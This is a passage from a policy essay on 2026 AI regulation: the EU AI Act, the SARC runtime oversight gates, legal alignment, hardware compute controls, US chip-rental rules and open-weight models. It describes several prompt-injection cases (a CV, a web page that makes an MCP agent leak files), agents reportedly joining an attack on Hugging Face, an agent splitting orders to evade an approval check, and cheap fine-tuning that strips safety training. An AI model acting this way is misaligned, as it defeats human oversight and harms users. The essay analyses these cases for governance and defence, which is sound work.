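Nobody can yet fine a company for breaching Articles 14, 15 or 26, but the rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

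The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the AI Office's new powers to those of European competition regulators. The AI Office can inspect company premises, demand information and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the same company.

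National authorities supervise most other companies, including deployers like the supermarket. If an authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That wait may be tolerable for a biased hiring tool, but it is very slow for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus did not fix this. The Omnibus did leave Articles 14, 15, 26 and 55 unamended, but the new ban and the AI Office's new powers are real changes, even if they aren't the ones Raposo wanted.

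The postponement also gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning them, even when a new design would be safer. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

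### From an article to a test

An applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the sorting program to rank that CV first. This is a prompt injection, and Article 15 requires the program to withstand such attacks to an appropriate degree. The article doesn't specify how many attacks may succeed or how to stop them. Several organisations supply those details.

| Step | Program that sorts job applications | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
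|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Parliament and Council, in Articles 9 to 15 | Parliament and Council, in Article 55 |
| Detailed requirements | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Independent experts who drafted the Code of Practice; the Commission assesses whether it is adequate |
| Company policy | The provider, in its risk and quality management | The provider, in its safety and security framework |
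| Test or control | The provider's engineers | The provider's engineers |
| Check | The provider, before sale; a national authority, afterwards | The AI Office |

A harmonised standard is a technical document that the Commission has requested and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. If the software company follows it, the law presumes that the company complies with the duties the standard covers. A standard might require the company to attack its program with planted instructions and record how often they work. The company would then set a limit on that rate, and its engineers could meet it by training the model, separating instructions from data as CaMeL does, or both.

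A provider may use the Code of Practice to show that it meets Article 55, but following the Code creates no presumption of conformity. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

Delays in writing the standards were one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. According to *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026), the Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council turned those deadlines into fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the standards may still not be ready by then.

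If they aren't, companies will have to interpret the law for themselves. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, companies unsure of what the law demands may take too much care or too little. Makers of some regulated products could also need an outside assessor, because they may assess their own products only if they have applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the high-risk requirements. Official guidance may help in the meantime. For example, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

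The new ban on sexual images shows how a law can work without a detailed standard. It applies to a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including refusal training (technical alignment) and filters and checks on prompts (architectural enforcement). Providers can choose among them, but the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. If one company invents a much better filter, others may have to adopt something comparable.

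### A human-oversight rule in SARC

Some researchers want to turn legal duties into code that checks a system while it runs, an approach known as computational compliance. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI agents. The name stands for state (what the agent can observe), action space (what it can do), reward (what it tries to achieve) and constraints (what limits it must respect).

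Besanson's main example is an agent that places orders for a company. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system and can disregard, override or reverse its output. Lawyers and managers first have to decide what this means for purchasing. In the example, they decide that the system will refuse any order of €50,000 or more unless a manager approves it within ten minutes.

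An engineer then writes the decision as a constraint with five fields:

- **source:** Article 14;
- **class:** escalation, meaning that the agent must hand the decision to a person (the other classes are hard limits, which block an action, and soft limits, which attach a cost to it);
- **condition:** the agent is creating a purchase order, and the amount is at least €50,000;
- **place of the check:** before the action;
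- **response:** send the order to a manager, wait up to 600 seconds, and refuse it if nobody answers.

When the agent proposes an order for €60,000, a program called the pre-action gate finds that the condition is true and holds the order. Another program, the escalation router, sends it to a purchasing manager. If the manager changes the order, the gate checks the new version before it goes out. Two more checkpoints watch actions while they run and after they finish. All four work like the reference monitor described earlier.

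Each step goes into a log that records who made the original request, which agent planned the order, which one placed it, under whose authority, and what each check found. An audit program then compares the log with the list of constraints to confirm that every relevant check took place at a suitable point with the promised response, and that someone had authority for the action. For 1,000 orders and three constraints, this takes about 3,000 comparisons, and the auditor doesn't need access to the model.

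Besanson also explains why a hard limit should block an action instead of lowering the agent's reward. Suppose a forbidden action earns *G* when nothing goes wrong, and with probability ε it causes a violation that costs the agent a penalty *M*. The action still pays if

(1 − ε)*G* − ε*M* > 0, or ε < *G*/(*G* + *M*).

With a gain of €1,000 and a penalty of €1 million, the agent should take the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below about 0.1%. A designer who knew that the chance was 0.01% could deter the agent by raising the penalty to just over €10 million. But no single penalty works for every chance of a violation, which is a good reason to use a gate when nobody knows what that chance is.

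Human reviewers can become a bottleneck. Besanson models them as a queue, with two managers who take six minutes on average to review an order. In the simulation, escalations keep them busy 42% of the time, and an order waits a little over a minute on average. If escalations kept them busy 90% of the time, the average wait would be about 26 minutes, and the system would refuse many orders before anyone looked at them. Even without a queue, about 19% of reviews would exceed the ten-minute limit if review times vary as the model assumes. A company could respond by hiring more managers or by pressing its current managers to approve orders faster.

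### What the simulation tested

Besanson compared SARC with four simpler arrangements in a simulated purchasing department. Each arrangement had 50 runs of 1,000 orders. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and the system was supposed to slow down when spending within 24 hours reached €475,000. The agent was rewarded for spending as much as possible, which gave it an incentive to break all three rules.

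| Average per 1,000 orders | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Times over the spending limit | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the fact | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| General policy program | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

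SARC did no better than ordinary workflow rules at stopping large orders. It did better on the spending limit because it had a response that slowed later orders, which Besanson did not give to the general policy program. Besanson acknowledges that the policy program would probably do about as well with the same response. SARC's claimed benefit is that it makes designers specify a response for every rule, so they are less likely to forget one.

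The audit program found no discrepancies in SARC's logs. This confirms that the software followed its specification, much as Tallam's tests did for the five-plane design. The main comparison assumed that the checks always detected violations. The comparison didn't test whether real managers make good decisions, or whether a court would accept the €50,000 rule as effective oversight. The extra delay of 21 milliseconds per step was also assumed rather than measured.

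### What a runtime check leaves out

According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 14 requires a system to give its overseers five abilities: to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it. A gate can let a manager overrule an order, but it can't ensure that the manager understands the order. A log looks the same whether the manager studied the order for five minutes or clicked "approve" without reading it.

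The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* suggests several ways to inform overseers, including system features, instructions and training. For example, engineers can show a manager the agent's evidence beside the order. The company could also test its managers by occasionally sending them orders they should refuse. But the company would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, because Article 14 gives no number.

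Other duties arise before the agent runs. SARC doesn't check the quality of training data, the provider's tests before release or the work of outside assessors. The first step, turning the article into the €50,000 rule, also remains a legal judgement. Besanson says that lawyers, managers and engineers should approve each rule together, give it an owner and review it when interpretations of the law change. Otherwise a system can record perfect compliance with a rule that no longer reflects the law.

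### Training systems to follow the law

Another approach is to make the model itself follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this idea, which it calls legal alignment. Developers could design systems to comply with legal rules, adapt the methods judges use to interpret rules in new situations, or borrow legal structures to address problems of trust and delegation.

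A legally aligned agent would refuse to make fraudulent claims in an advertisement and respect copyright when building a website, whether or not those laws formally apply to AI. Today, developers largely write the principles their models follow. Kolt and colleagues argue that laws made by accountable democratic institutions have a better claim to guide systems that affect everyone. They describe legal alignment as a minimum, since an action can be legal and still harmful.

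Developers would face a difficult choice about whose law an agent should follow if it works for a French user, runs on an Irish server and affects someone in Brazil. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a model. Developers would also have to choose whether to read a rule literally or in light of its purpose.

Kolt and colleagues say that legal alignment is not a substitute for regulation. It shapes AI systems, not the companies behind them. Regulation can support legal alignment, for example by giving researchers the access they need to test whether a deployed system follows the law. A provider whose model follows the law would still have to report incidents and pay any fines.

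The July attack is another reason to keep outside controls. Many of the agents joined in after writing that the attack was outside their task, so a developer would need to test how a legally aligned model behaves as well as what it knows about the law.

### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

When a duty is turned into a measurable rule, an agent can satisfy the rule without serving the duty's purpose. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and AI researchers call it proxy gaming when a model does it. An agent that wants to avoid Besanson's €50,000 check could split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000. Neither would trigger the check, and the log would show full compliance. The simulation couldn't reveal this tactic because it drew order sizes at random.

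A company can game rules too. Under the Act, AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". Whether it counts as one depends partly on the purpose the provider states, so a company could describe a system that prevents accidents as a tool for improving performance. It could also choose easy test cases, or appoint an overseer who has no time to do the job.

One reply is that the legal duty still applies when a company gets around the measure. Under the Omnibus, for example, a component whose failure would endanger health or safety counts as a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. A standard also protects a company only for the duties that the standard covers. The AI Office can demand explanations, inspect records and bring in outside experts, who might notice two €30,000 orders to the same supplier a minute apart. SARC's logs would make those orders easier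 to find.

Lawmakers can also write duties in terms of results, as they did for sexual images. A provider that installs a filter to comply with that rule must make sure it works and respond when people report ways around it. But this brings back some of the uncertainty that standards are meant to remove, because a company may not know in advance whether a regulator will consider its safeguards good enough. A sensible compromise is to use precise rules for routine checks and keep the broader duty for cases where someone has followed the rules in bad faith. This requires regulators with enough staff and technical skill to recognise those cases. No one knows yet how common they will be under the high-risk rules, which don't apply until December 2027.

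Under the test in the first section, the ban on sexual images and the technology for preventing them are complements. A better filter prevents more harm if the law makes other providers match it, and the law achieves more when good filters exist. The exemption for older high-risk systems could cause interference, because it may discourage a provider from making its product safer. For an order of €60,000, runtime checks and legal alignment are substitutes, because a model that asks for approval unprompted adds little if the gate would stop the order anyway. If an agent could split the order in two, the gate would offer no protection, and much more would depend on whether the model respects the purpose of the rule.

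## Controls on chips and computing power, and the problem of open-weight models

American and European laws bind companies that a regulator can identify and fine. Someone outside the reach of these laws who has enough chips could still build a dangerous system. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, an essay by Otto Barten, concludes that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe should therefore work on regulation before alignment.

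### The case for putting regulation first

Barten is concerned with one kind of disaster, in which an extremely capable AI system takes control away from people. Aligning one such system doesn't prevent this, because somebody else can build an unaligned one, and people are safe only if nobody ever does.

Barten considers three ways to ensure that. The first aligned system could stop anyone from building an unaligned one, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act". His toy example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Alternatively, aligned systems could defend people against unaligned ones indefinitely, or governments could control who has access to advanced AI. No leading laboratory seems to be planning a pivotal act, and Barten expects attackers to beat defenders, so regulation looks like the best option.

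Governments would need these rules even if a few laboratories had solved alignment, because careless developers would remain. Rules strong enough to stop almost every developer could also stop those few laboratories. If governments could maintain such a ban for as long as necessary, they would prevent the disaster without anyone solving alignment.

Much depends on that "if", because Barten uses "AI regulation" to mean any solution that can limit anyone's access to advanced AI. Regulation in this sense works by definition, but a real law might fail to limit access. Barten accepts that all three routes look difficult.

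The value of alignment also depends on whether the rules ban advanced AI or license some developers to build it. With licences, people are safe only if the licensed developers align their systems and the rules keep everyone else out. If alignment has a 60% chance of succeeding and the rules have an independent 50% chance, the chance of safety is 30%. Raising the chance of alignment to 80% would add 10 percentage points. If the rules had a 90% chance of working, the same improvement would add 18 points, so alignment and regulation are complements here. OpenAI, whose own agents attacked Hugging Face, would probably hold a licence under any such system.

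Alignment would be useful alongside a ban only as a backup in case the ban failed. It might be a poor backup, because people who break a ban may also be careless about alignment.

A reader of the essay objected that an aligned system could detect and stop dangerous ones. Barten replied that only a state could legally stop people from building AI, so the system would be helping to enforce regulation, and that getting the rules in place matters more now. This is a fair answer about priorities, but in giving it Barten accepts that alignment could make regulation work better. His reply also doesn't explain how a state would find out that someone on the other side of the world was breaking the rules.

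### Hardware controls

Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms or data. Training a frontier model takes large buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and as of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips. But the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies to report their own computing power, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. None of the three has an independent technical way to check the figures.

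Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how ready each one was. Some have versions at different stages.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' usage records; rough monitoring of electricity use; inspections of data centres; cutting off cloud customers; export controls |
| Near-term (needs engineering but no basic research) | Identity checks on cloud customers; a register of chips; location checks using software; limits on cluster size imposed outside the chip |
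| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model; guarantee processors; remote disablement |
| Speculative | Limits on cluster size built into the chip; training runs that start only when several parties sign digitally |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

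Reporting is the simplest control. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. If 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A regulator could calculate this total from billing records without seeing the model. But a customer can divide the work among several cloud companies. According to an analysis by the research organisation RAND, cited by Ansari, a company could disguise the training of the model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² each. Cloud records also don't cover companies that own their chips.

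A location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light travels 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to make a round trip. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy, but an owner whose chip never replied quickly would need to explain why. Researchers estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

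Training spreads one model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so restricting communication between chips could limit the size of a cluster. Chips could communicate quickly within an approved group but slowly with anything outside it. One proposal would limit outside traffic to less than a gigabyte per second. Nobody has worked out which speed would prevent frontier training without also crippling scientific computing. New training methods also need much less communication, and start-ups have already used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, and it's unclear whether these methods can work at that scale.

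#### Guarantee processors and remote disablement

The most ambitious design is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), by Petrie and colleagues. It places a second "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.

Suppose two governments agree that neither will allow a training run above 10²⁷ operations without the other's consent. Each chip's guarantee processor would hold a digital licence for a certain number of operations, count them, and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. It would accept a new licence only if both governments had signed it. It could also produce signed records of the total, so that an inspector could check a run's size without seeing the model. If someone forced the enclosure open, the processor would erase its secret keys and could blow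 fuses to disable the chip permanently.

Governments could update the rules without replacing the chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. According to Ansari, nobody has yet manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack. Nobody has published how much sending all the AI chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip.

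Remote disablement also relies on licences that expire. In one proposal, a chip whose licence has run out drops to 1% of its normal performance. Unlike an ordinary export ban, this control would keep working after a chip had been smuggled. The main objection is political. A country that bought such chips would give a foreign government, most likely the American one, the power to switch off its data centres. Requiring several governments to agree before any shutdown would make this easier to accept, but nobody has worked out the details.

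All such controls have to withstand an owner who can take the chip apart, but Ansari argues that they don't need to be unbreakable. They can deter a company if breaking them costs more than obeying the rules. A government laboratory could probably defeat a single chip, but opening and altering thousands by hand would be prohibitively expensive and would leave evidence for inspectors. The greater danger is that a state plants a weakness at the factory, which would cause a shared failure across every chip in the production run.

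### Why laws and hardware controls need each other

A regulator can inspect companies in its own country and demand their records, but treaties between rival states depend more on technology, and the technology they need is the least ready. States that don't trust each other would want counters on the chips, proof of how a model was trained, and perhaps off-switches, all of which Ansari places in the research stage. Until such tools exist, it would be hard to verify compliance with a precise treaty limit on training, or with any other agreement to pace AI development.

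Hardware controls in turn depend on law. A chipmaker that voluntarily added a guarantee processor would make its chips more expensive and possibly slower than its competitors', and many customers would prefer a chip that no government could switch off. Ansari thinks controls that require new hardware are effectively unavailable under voluntary schemes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) goes further, arguing that getting chipmakers to adopt the technology is a bigger obstacle than making it work.

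These laws and hardware controls are complements by the first section's test. A more accurate counter prevents more harm if the law requires every large data centre to use it, and a legal limit is more effective if regulators can measure what it limits. This dependence can also delay both, because legislators hesitate to require a device that doesn't exist and companies hesitate to develop one that nobody requires. Ansari recommends that governments fund the research now but not pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

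Governments have little time to build controls into chips. Ansari cites an estimate that these controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, so work that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can impose new designs only while a few companies in friendly countries make the best chips, and Ansari thinks this advantage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one.

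Inspectors can already visit data centres, and large ones are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. This would be enough to begin enforcing a limit on the largest training runs, but far too little for Barten's purpose, which requires that nobody ever evades the controls.

### When a limit on training moves the work elsewhere

Most legal thresholds count only the computing power used for training. But developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power at inference, when the trained model responds to requests. It can reason for longer, for example, or try a problem many times.

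Many controls work at either stage. A cloud company can check the identity of a customer who rents chips to train a model, or of one who sends requests to a finished model, and it can cut off either. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, proposes a "conditional substitution principle" that says when one version can stand in for the other. (This isn't the first section's sense of substitutes.) Under the principle, controlling only one stage gives comparable coverage to controlling only the other if two conditions hold:

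- the activity that the regulator cares about happens mainly at the stage it controls;
- developers can replace computing power at one stage with computing power at the other only to a limited extent.

If either condition fails, the activity escapes to the uncontrolled stage.

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a firm wants results that would normally require a run of 10²⁶. The firm trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, then has it attempt each problem 100 times and pick the best answer. If an attempt takes 10¹⁵ operations, each answer takes 10¹⁷. After a billion answers, the firm has used 10²⁶ operations on inference, ten times the limit on training, without breaking the law. The limit fails to restrain the firm because most of the computing happens at inference and the firm could easily substitute inference for training.

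The legislature might respond by limiting the computing power used for each answer. The firm could then collect the model's best answers and briefly train it to produce similar ones on the first attempt. This moves part of the work back into training but uses little enough computing power to stay under the original limit.

Ansari argues that hardware controls become more important in these circumstances, because both stages run on chips. A guarantee processor could count every operation, whatever its purpose. But regulators couldn't tell from the total whether a model had been writing recipes or trying to break into computers, so they would still need tests of what the model can do and some idea of how people use it.

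Cost limits the exchange more for some users than for others. A company trains a model once but pays for inference on every answer, so one with a billion requests to serve has a strong reason to train a better model instead. In the same example, a criminal who needs 1,000 good answers would use only 10²⁰ operations. The second condition is therefore most likely to fail for rare but serious misuse, which is much of what the limit is meant to prevent.

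Nobody has tested the principle with data, and it doesn't specify how much exchange is too much. But it does expose a weakness in current law, because the EU's and California's thresholds both count the computing power used for training but not for inference.

### The US rule on renting chips

The United States already restricts access to computing power, but it targets China rather than dangerous AI in general. It began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies started renting them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. In May 2026 the government clarified that sellers also need a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Quartz, 2026), but Chinese companies could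 still rent the chips.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts renting. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it wants to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them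 would reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The rule anticipates several ways around it:

- A company can't stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over several sites, because capacity in linked data centres counts together, including in a distributed cloud (The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)).
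- Chips already installed abroad can require a licence if their owner starts using them for restricted customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).
- A data centre needs a licence if it trains models for restricted companies instead of renting them the chips (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).
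- An exception for the systems that recommend products or posts doesn't extend to generative models (The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026)).

Suppliers also need licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Data centres that already serve restricted customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, and BIS will decide case by case, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports.

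The threshold applies to available computing capacity, so a company gains nothing by moving work from training to inference. In this respect the rule is better designed than the hypothetical training limit above.

Enforcement still relies on paperwork. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This process doesn't measure what the chips are doing. The rule forbids a Chinese company from renting chips through a firm that appears to have no connection with it, but a supplier may not detect this. Location checks wouldn't help much, because the chips would be in a permitted place even though the customer using them is not permitted.

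The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside export controls, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. It now says its 2023 rules already covered such services, which could expose companies that relied on the earlier advice.

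#### Reported effects

Chinese developers expect delays. Moonshot thinks the usual six months between its major releases could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship model might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and the rule could push the release into 2027.

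These reports rely on unnamed sources and appeared when the rule was only a week old. Z.AI's delay is also partly due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation affect smaller updates sooner, while the chip rule matters more for the large training runs behind flagship models.

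Chinese companies are already adapting. Moonshot has looked for more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China could end up less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs.

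This could interfere with the hardware controls described above. A treaty that relied on guarantee processors would be much harder to enforce if China trained its models on chips outside American jurisdiction. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones encourage evasion. The rule may therefore slow Chinese models now but leave the United States with less influence over how China builds them later.

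The rule also has little to do with how safe a model is. A supplier needs a licence to provide 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company with excellent safeguards, but not to provide 100,000 to an American company with poor ones. The rule tests whether governments can control access to chips, which Barten's proposal requires, but not whether they would use that control to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why open weights are harder to control

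The November rule repealed an earlier US control on exporting the weights of some AI models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Controls on chips have much less effect once a developer has published a model's weights, because the expensive training is finished. Anyone can copy the weights, and smaller models run on ordinary computers.

Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards around a model. When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer can filter requests, monitor conversations, limit how much each customer uses, and close accounts. Someone who downloads the model can run it without any of these. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or fix flaws in them that it discovers later.

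Ansari's September paper explains how this differs from fine-tuning, or further training, on a company's platform. A customer may train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but a separate filter can still block its answers and the company can suspend the account. A person running the model at home can remove both the refusals and the filter. The paper lists 20 inference-stage controls, and most of those that depend on a platform become ineffective in this case, leaving hardware as the main place to intervene.

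Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Mozilla estimated in September that the gap was three to six months, and the chip rule and measures against distillation might widen it to nine months. If open-weight models were also nine months behind in hacking, one that matched OpenAI's Astra, released in September, would appear around June 2027. It may take longer, because Chinese models are particularly weak in cybersecurity.

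#### What a developer can build in before release

The usual safeguard inside a model is training it to refuse harmful requests, but this training is easy to undo. Gomes describes 2024 experiments in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model.

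Some researchers try to make models resist such tampering. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found the available techniques insufficient, because a few dozen examples and a few minutes of training could still remove the safeguards. Ansari (2026) also rates output filtering as inadequate against anyone with moderate skill who can change the weights.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Fine-tuning is then less effective, because it has to teach the missing knowledge instead of just switching off a refusal. Filtering the data this way is more promising for specialised subjects, such as how to make a particular pathogen, than for hacking, which uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming and defence. It also doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents.

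Developers could also let people run a model without seeing its weights. DistilLock, a 2025 design, keeps a large model in a protected area of the user's device, where the user can train a smaller model on its answers but can't copy or alter the original. Users lose much of what makes open weights useful. Most such protected areas also run on ordinary processors, which are too slow for the largest models. In a 2025 test with DeepSeek models, GPUs were on average 12 times as fast.

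None of these measures comes close to replacing the safeguards lost on release. The decision to publish therefore matters more than any later control, and a developer should test the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed.

#### Could restricting access make things worse?

Gomes argues that restrictions can reduce safety by driving people to use AI where nobody monitors it. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer GPUs. For much of the world, open-weight models are the most practical way to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. If governments restrict them without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers beyond the reach of Western law. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

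This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increase harm overall. Suppose a restriction stops 70% of dangerous users, and the other 30% become more dangerous because nobody can see them. Total harm rises only if they become more than 3.3 times as dangerous as before. Gomes doesn't estimate either number. Ansari's April paper cites a judgement that diversion of restricted chips has been fairly small so far.

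The argument is also stronger for cloud services than for open weights. Pushing someone off a monitored cloud service loses information about what they are doing, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home was never monitored. In response, Gomes proposes publishing the weights and putting the monitoring in the chips, with three initial rules: chips would log large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, and chips would check in regularly or lose some of their abilities.

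That might work for large models in data centres, once most chips have the necessary parts. It wouldn't cover older chips or small models on personal computers, and strict limits on small models would disrupt much harmless research and business.

Openness also helps defenders directly. Hugging Face, for example, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too, so the benefit depends on whether defenders use it better. The case for openness is strong for models that offer little help with serious attacks, but much weaker for a model like Astra, because a developer can't take the weights back if releasing them proves to be a mistake.

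Open weights also change how safeguards combine. On a company's platform, refusal training and outside filters substitute for each other. Publishing the weights removes the filters, so the safeguards inside the model have to prevent more of the harm, even though they become much easier to remove. Laws and hardware controls still complement each other for large models in data centres, but they can do very little about a small model on a personal computer after its release.

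## Who should be responsible for what: the proposals of 2026

Lawmakers and AI companies spent much of 2026 proposing new duties for the people who build, test and use AI. Duties achieve little if the responsible party cannot carry them out, or if a danger arises between two parties and neither is responsible for it. A study of the software that connects AI agents found both problems.

### Duties without a mechanism

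Agents rely on shared protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages with tools and with one another. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, an agent can use one program to fetch web pages and another to open files. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such a setup; security researchers at Snyk Labs first reported the attack. A user asks the agent to summarise a web page. Text hidden in the page tells the agent to read a private file and send the contents to the attacker, and the agent does so. Each program works as intended, but no rule prevents text from the web from triggering the reading and sending of private files, and neither program's maker is responsible for such a rule.

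To find out how common such gaps are, Zheng and colleagues gathered the official documents and code for five protocols and used software to help extract the clauses that affect security. They noted whom each clause bound and whether it was compulsory ("must"), recommended ("should"), optional or absent. They then translated the clauses into a mathematical model of what each protocol allows and used a model checker to search for any sequence of steps that ends in a security failure, such as an agent passing on more authority than it received. Where possible, they replayed the sequence on the protocol's software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code that programmers use to add the protocol to a product.

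They also compiled 35 responsibility records for four of the protocols. Each record lists the party responsible for a control under the specification, the enforcement they found in the SDK, and the kind of gap between the two.

They found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification makes somebody responsible for a job but the SDK has no mechanism for doing it. For instance, MCP servers must clean up the output of their tools, but the SDK did not do this, and five test attacks passed through it unchanged. Apart from basic checks on message formats and sessions, the only control with both an owner and working enforcement was an identity check in the Agent Network Protocol.

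No protocol assigned responsibility for the links between protocols. Zheng and colleagues modelled eight combinations of protocols and tested 43 security requirements at the points where the two protocols meet, and 30 failed. In one case, hostile text from a tool crossed into a second protocol and led to an agent receiving more powers than it had been granted, with no complete log of how it happened.

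These figures don't show how often real systems fail. Zheng and colleagues chose many of the requirements themselves, and some cover protections that a protocol's designers never promised. A company can write a check that its SDK lacks, but it will do so only if it knows that the check is its responsibility. Where two protocols meet, the specifications don't assign that responsibility. An owner and a mechanism form a chain, so they are complements by the first section's test.

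Laws can fail in the same way, so it helps to ask, for each of the 2026 proposals, who would set the standard, build the safeguard, test it, stop a dangerous system and pay for harm.

### The main proposals

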